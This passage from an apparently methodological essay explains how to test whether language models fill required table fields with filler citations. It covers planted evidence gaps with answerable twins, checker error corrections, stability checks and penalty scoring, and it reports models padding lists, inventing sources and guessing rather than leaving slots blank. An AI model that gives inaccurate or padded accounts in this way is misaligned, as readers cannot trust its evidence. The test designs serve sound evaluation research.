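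An uneven checker can also hide a real decline. Suppose true support falls from 80% in early slots to 70% in late ones. The checker accepts 95% of good citations in every slot, but it catches 80% of bad ones in early slots and only 50% in late slots. The measured score then rises slightly, from 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80% to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 81.5%. This could happen if the late errors are subtler. Goo and colleagues set a threshold that caught 90% of bad citations drawn from unrelated passages of a paper, but it caught only 37% of claims that people had marked as unsupported by a passage on the right topic.

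Applying one correction to the whole table doesn't help. If the experimenter estimates the error rates from early slots and uses them everywhere, the late score becomes

$$\theta_{\text{late}} = \frac{0.72 + 0.80 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = 69\%$$

so the false decline grows from 8 points to almost 11. With the late slots' own rates, the denominator is 0.65 and the result is the true 80%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure in real data when comparing two models on biology questions. With a shared correction, the better model appeared to be worse, and the interval around that wrong answer excluded zero. Fiedler recommends checking the denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, separately for each group before trusting any correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* offers another approach, since its estimation method (2026) has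 a version that lets the error rates vary between groups of outputs.

A checker with the same error rates everywhere is less dangerous. It multiplies every difference by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, so a decline looks smaller than it is but keeps its direction. The table applies this to the error rates that Goo and colleagues measured on 208 scientific claims:

| Checker | Good citations accepted | Bad citations caught | How a true 10-point decline would appear |
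|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 4.4 points |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 3.8 points |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | 2.6 points |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 97% | 2.2 points |

Detecting a difference of 4.4 points takes roughly five times as many slots as detecting one of 10 points. A study that reports no decline with one of these checkers may have been too small to detect it.

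The experimenter therefore needs many human labels. Detecting that a checker accepts 95% of good citations early in the output and 85% late takes about 137 good citations from each end. If 80% of citations are good, people must judge about 170 from each end to find that many. But with 250 human verdicts from each end, the experimenter could detect a 10-point decline in support without a checker.

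The checker can still add something if the experimenter uses it to refine the human labels. A method called PPI++ starts with the average of the human labels, then adjusts it by how much the checker's average over all citations differs from its average over the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

λ sets how much weight the checker's verdicts get, and a poor checker gets little. In the example with the false decline, the 170 human labels from the late slots give a standard error of 3.1 points on their own. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 4.3 points even with unlimited checker verdicts, which is less precise than using the labels alone. PPI++ with the best λ gives about 2.5 points, as precise as having people judge 255 citations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that other correction methods can become biased if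 the labelled citations differ systematically from the rest, so the experimenter should choose citations to label at random from each position.

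## Building tests that catch filler

Rotating the rows shows whether evidence gets worse later in a table, and human labels show whether the checker is reliable in those later rows. But a model can cite badly even when a good source is available, so a bad entry isn't always filler. To find filler, the experimenter needs slots where the only correct entry is a blank. The council's table can provide them if the experimenter controls which policies have evidence.

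### Documents with planted gaps

The experimenter writes a packet of short documents about each of the six policies, all set in an invented town. One document in each packet is a study that measures the policy's effect on road deaths. The others cover the same subject without measuring that effect, like the survey of drivers who admit to speeding. To create a gap, the experimenter replaces the study with a document of the same length that also doesn't measure the effect, such as a report on what the policy cost. Deleting the study would also shorten the input, which might itself change the model's behaviour.

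The town is invented because models have read about real speed cameras. If the packet had no study of them, a model could cite a published study from memory, and the slot would then have a correct answer. The prompt therefore tells the model to use only the supplied documents. The planted studies also report unusual figures, so a familiar published figure in the table must have come from memory. If a model may have seen the test in training, the experimenter can invent a new town, just as Usman's templates can produce new posts and tickets.

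Four policies have a study in each table and two don't. The gaps rotate through three versions, so that every policy takes a turn without evidence:

| Version | Policies without a study |
|---|---|
| 1 | Speed cameras and roundabouts |
| 2 | Lower speed limits and cycle lanes |
| 3 | School bags and the safety pledge |

A Latin square supplies six row orders. Two schemas list the same fields in the same order. One accepts only text in the evidence and source fields, and the other also accepts null, so each of those cells must contain text in half the runs. Combining everything gives 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 tables.

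Those tables contain 216 source cells, 36 in each row position. In each position, 24 are answerable and 12 are not, split evenly between the schemas. Every unanswerable slot has two answerable twins with the same policy, row and schema, but with the policy's study in the packet. Every table has exactly two gaps, so an unanswerable slot and its twins come from tables missing the same amount of evidence.

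One town provides only six unanswerable required source slots per row position. Twenty towns provide 720 tables and 120 such slots per position, which is enough to detect large differences.

Both schemas are worth trying before the main run. *ExtractBench* reports that 62% of outputs were valid with a résumé schema in the prompt, but all three providers rejected that schema in their enforced modes.

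### What each trap catches

Unanswerable slots catch filler, while their twins catch models that leave blanks too readily. Offering null in half the runs helps to separate the possible causes:

| Unanswerable slot, null forbidden | Unanswerable slot, null allowed | Answerable twin, null allowed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | Blank | Correct source | The requirement causes the filler |
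| Filler | Filler | Correct source | The model doesn't use the escape value |
| Filler | Blank | Blank | The model leaves blanks whether or not evidence exists |
| "No study found" | Blank | Correct source | The model is honest under both schemas |

A test can't distinguish the first row from the third without twins, or the first from the second unless it offers null. A developer can solve the problem in the first row by changing the schema, but the problem in the second row requires a different model or more training.

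The six-policy table can't show how a model pads a list, because the prompt specifies the rows. Using the same documents, the experimenter can instead ask for every policy with a measured effect on deaths and set a minimum of six. Only four policies qualify, so the minimum forces the model to fill two more slots. The experimenter can also repeat Barali and Paudel's two controls, one run without a minimum and one with a minimum of four, which the documents can meet.

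Their results also show why unreadable outputs need their own category. Qwen3.5-0.8B often wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema, and the scoring software couldn't read 36.6% of its outputs. The rules counted these as empty lists, so a minimum appeared to shorten the model's lists by 0.59 entries. A more lenient program found that the model listed too many items about half the time, with or without the minimum.

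Barali and Paudel sort outputs into four groups: padded, short with a note that items are missing, short without a note, and unreadable. They count a list as padded even if the model adds a note disclosing the filler. This rule makes sense for the council too, since software that reads only the list would miss the note.

### A value, a null or nothing at all

*ExtractBench* distinguishes a field that contains a value, a field that contains an explicit null, and a field that is missing from the output. It counts a hallucination when the correct entry is null but the model gives a value, and an omission when a value exists but the field is missing. Applied to the council's source column, with the remaining combinations filled in, the distinction gives six outcomes:

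| Does the packet contain a study? | Model names a source | Model writes null | Field is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct or wrong source | Unjustified blank | Omission |
| No | Filler | Correct blank | Unexplained gap |

Filler and omissions need separate counts because filler is harder for the reader to find. Suppose two models each make 36 mistakes in the 216 source cells, so both are 83% accurate. One gives 30 pieces of filler and leaves out 6 sources, and the other gives 6 and leaves out 30. The official can see the second model's gaps and look for those sources, but has to open every source in the table to find the first model's filler.

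A null also differs from a missing field, since a null means there is no entry to give, while a field could be missing because the output was cut off. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that should sometimes decline to act, shows how much scores can depend on the treatment of silence. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have declined, it did so without explanation. The main score counts these runs as failures because the user has nothing to act on. Giving them full credit would raise the score of one of the 17 models, Kimi K2.5, by 24.1 points.

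Another category is the readable refusal. When Usman required Claude Opus 4.8 to fill in a form about an untranscribed call, it returned valid JSON with its own fields, including a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This response breaks the requested schema, but a program could easily recognise it.

Leaving out invalid outputs can make a model look much better than it is. Across the six models in *ExtractBench*, 72.9% of fields were right in valid outputs, but only 4.6% were right when invalid outputs counted as failures. GPT-5 had the best accuracy on valid outputs (80.4%), but only 13 of its 35 outputs were valid, and ten of those were credit agreements, the easiest type of document. A report should therefore give accuracy both for valid outputs alone and with invalid outputs counted as failures.

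### Real sources that add nothing

In the planted packets, the experimenter knows which documents are useless, so a citation to the cost report is known to be filler. Nobody has labelled the sources in an ordinary research report, but two further checks could help there. Both are proposals, although researchers have tested checks similar to one of them. The planted packets would be a good place to try both, because the right verdicts are known.

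In a removal test, the experimenter deletes one entry and asks a judge whether the conclusion has lost support. If it hasn't, the entry may be filler. But the test can also flag good evidence when entries overlap. Suppose a review and a trial each show that speed cameras save lives, and a third entry is a poll about the cameras' popularity. Deleting any one of the three leaves the conclusion supported, so the test would flag all three.

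Testing different combinations fixes this. With φ standing for support, as in the formula for citation precision, entry *e* is useful to conclusion *c* if there is at least one set *A* of the other entries for which

$$\phi(A, c) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(A \cup \{e\}, c) = 1$$

The review passes because adding it to the poll turns an unsupported conclusion into a supported one. The poll fails because adding it never has that effect. With three entries, the judge has to consider eight combinations, including the empty one. With ten entries there are 1,024, so the test is practical for a row of a table but not for a long report.

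*MiniVer-V* (2026) tests a similar idea on fact-checks of 195 short videos. Its system discards evidence as long as what remains is enough for a verdict. This cut the average from 5.4 pieces of evidence per video to 4.1 without making the verdicts worse, so about 24% of the selected evidence was redundant. Redundant evidence isn't necessarily filler, though, because it can be a sound second source.

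A different kind of removal test reruns the model without one of its documents. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) does this repeatedly. A model judges a claim and names its evidence, the software removes that evidence, and the model judges the claim again using what is left. If the verdict stays the same after all the supporting evidence is gone, the model was probably not relying on it.

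Rerunning the model without a piece of evidence measures how much that evidence influenced the answer, not how well it supports it. *ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example with ten retrieved documents, in which the answer cited exactly the two it should have. Removing one of those two had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. Rerunning is therefore useful for studying how the model reached a conclusion, but to check whether the conclusion is sound, it is better to ask a judge whether the remaining evidence supports it.

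**Reassignment.** The experimenter attaches a citation to a different claim and asks whether it fits as well there. Filler is often so general that it would. The speeding survey is no better as evidence for the safety pledge than for reflective school bags. A judge could rate how well each source fits its own claim and the five others, on a scale from 0 to 1. These ratings are hypothetical:

| What the judge sees | Own claim | Average of the other five | Difference |
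|---|---|---|---|
| A study of speed cameras | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The survey of drivers who admit to speeding | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| A review of all six policies | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| The review's passage on speed cameras | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Taking the difference corrects for a lenient judge that scores any source about road safety at least 0.6, but it also wrongly flags the review, which is good evidence for every claim. Showing the judge only the cited passage avoids that mistake.

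Asking the judge a stricter question would also help. In one judging prompt from *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026), the judge must decide, from the passage alone, whether it "licenses the claim exactly as worded". The speeding survey should fail that test for all six claims. No published work seems to have tested reassignment itself, so its error rates are unknown.

### Sources that come back when the model runs again

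Repeating a request is a cheap way to look for invented sources. In *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues measured how often titles recurred across repeated runs of the same request:

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different titles}}{\text{total number of citations}}$$

They calculated this separately for valid and invalid references:

| Model | Valid references | Invalid references |
|---|---|---|
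| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Phi-4 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Valid references were more stable than invalid ones in all thirteen models. But DeepSeek's invalid references recurred more often than Phi-4's valid ones, so a single cutoff wouldn't work for every model.

The stability formula can't produce a score of 1, which Xu and colleagues describe as perfect consistency. If a model gives the same five titles in each of three runs, there are 5 different titles among 15 citations, and stability is 1 − 5/15 = 0.67. For *R* runs without repeats inside a list, the maximum is 1 − 1/*R*. *GhostCite* used 4, 6 or 12 runs depending on the length of the list, so the maximums were 0.75, 0.83 and 0.92. GPT-5's score of 0.51 is therefore closer to perfect consistency than it looks.

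For a single source slot, dividing by the maximum gives a score that does run from 0 to 1. If *R* runs name *U* different sources in the slot, the score is

$$\frac{1 - U/R}{1 - 1/R} = \frac{R - U}{R - 1}$$

Three runs that name the same source score 1, and three that name different sources score 0.

Naser uses repetition as a filter. References that a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a real publication 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for references that appeared once. References given by three or more models matched 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for those from only one model. Agreement between models from the same family is weaker evidence, however. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had far more references in common than most pairs did, perhaps because of shared training.

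More than a quarter of the references the filter rejects are real. It also accepts any error that the model makes consistently. About 11% of the repeated references failed to match a publication, though some of those may be real papers with imperfect details. Consistent errors can come from the literature itself. Xu and colleagues found the same incorrect reference to a paper called AugMix in 16 published papers, and a model trained on those papers could easily repeat it every time.

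In the council's test, checking for stability across runs would miss most of the filler. The speeding survey is in the packet on every run, so a model that misuses it once may do so each time. With live web search, a sound source may fail the check because the search returned different pages. The check is most useful when a model cites from memory, but even then it mainly catches invented evidence rather than irrelevant evidence.

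### A score that makes guessing unprofitable

If a correct entry earns 1 point and both a blank and a wrong entry earn 0, a model can never lose by guessing. To change that, wrong entries need a penalty. Let *p* be the chance that the model's entry is right and *w* the penalty for a wrong one. Filling the slot then has an expected score of

$$p - (1 - p)w$$

This is greater than 0, the score for a blank, only when *p* > *w*/(1 + *w*). If the experimenter wants filling to pay only when *p* exceeds some threshold *t*, then *w*/(1 + *w*) must equal *t*, which gives

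$$w = \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 90% confidence, the expected score for filling the slot is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. It falls to zero at 75% confidence and −1 at 50%.

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose putting this rule in the prompts of ordinary benchmarks. They mistakenly give the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2. Their formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

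The rule can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on short factual questions, and the last column below applies the rule to its figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Average score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −2.01 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.56 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it scores much worse under the rule because it guessed on nearly every question it didn't know. Both models would have scored higher if they hadn't answered any questions.

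A small penalty may not discourage filler. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions without telling the model. Its prompts offer 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and a loss of 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong answer. If three options remain and the model assumes one is correct, a random guess appears to have a one-in-three chance of being right. The expected score for guessing is then above zero at the two lower penalties and exactly zero, the same as abstaining, at the highest. A model that picks an answer may therefore be following the scoring rule sensibly without detecting that the slot is unanswerable.

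Stating a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested an equivalent rule on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At *t* = 0.75, all 12 scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than a percentage point, so these models responded much more to the wording than to the number.

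Moon suggests a consistency check that would suit the council's test. If a model leaves a slot blank at a threshold of 0.5, it shouldn't fill the same slot at 0.9, where the penalty is higher. One model was inconsistent in this way on 40% of questions. Larger models may do better. Moon reports that four frontier models in a case study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 they scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for training models to follow the stated threshold directly.

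For the council, the experimenter should keep the instructions identical under both schemas and repeat part of the test with different wording. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of an extra sentence about blanks for the effect of allowing null.

### Why the answerable twins matter

The next table shows the rule applied to one table's six source cells, with null allowed. The four hypothetical models are each right 85% of the time when they fill an answerable slot, and any entry in an unanswerable slot is wrong. The last column gives the share of twin pairs in which the model fills the answerable slot correctly and leaves the unanswerable one blank.

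| Model | Expected sound sources | Expected bad sources | Score at *t* = 0.75 | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills all six slots | 3.4 | 2.6 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Fills each slot on a coin toss | 1.7 | 1.3 | −2.2 | 21% |
| Leaves everything blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fills only the four answerable slots | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 85% |

The model that leaves every slot blank comes second on score and handles every unanswerable slot correctly, but it is useless to the council. The twins reveal this because the model still leaves the slot blank when the packet contains the study. *AgentAbstain* scores its pairs similarly. It multiplies success on the task where the agent should act by credit on the one where it should abstain, so an agent that always abstains or always acts scores zero.

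Giving a point for each correct blank would distort the threshold, though it might seem fairer. A blank would then have a positive expected score whenever the model assigned some probability to no study existing. If that probability were 10%, the model would need more than 77.5% confidence to justify filling the slot, instead of 75%. It is better to leave blanks at 0 and report the results for twins separately.

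### What to report for each slot

The report should break the results down by slot. The figures below are invented. They cover one model's source slot in the first and last rows across 20 towns. Each column covers 240 answerable and 120 unanswerable slots.

| Result | Row 1, required | Row 1, null allowed | Row 6, required | Row 6, null allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answerable slots** | | | | |
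| Correct source | 90% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Wrong source | 10% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Blank | 0% | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| **Unanswerable slots** | | | | |
| Invented source | 10% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Real but irrelevant source | 60% | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Null or "no study found" | 30% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| **All slots** | | | | |
| Average score at *t* = 0.75 | −0.30 | 0.27 | −0.63 | 0.23 |

When null is allowed, filler takes up 20% of the unanswerable slots in both rows, so position alone makes no difference. Requiring an entry adds 50 percentage points in the first row and 70 in the last. This model's main problem is being required to give an entry, and a late position makes it worse. Most of the filler consists of real documents, so checking that the documents exist would not catch it.

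The scores are calculated from the percentages above them. In the last column, answerable slots average 0.80 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.65 and unanswerable ones average −3 × 0.20 = −0.60. Two thirds of the slots are answerable, so the overall score is (2 × 0.65 − 0.60)/3 = 0.23.

Alongside these results, a report should give the following for each slot:

- the number of outputs, and how many were unreadable, refused the form or left the field out
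- the share of twin pairs with both slots right
- the stability score and the number of runs behind it
- the checker's error rates on good and bad citations, measured against human labels for that slot
- a margin of error that allows for slots in the same table being related

It should also include the exact prompt and both schemas, so that other researchers can repeat the test with a new town.
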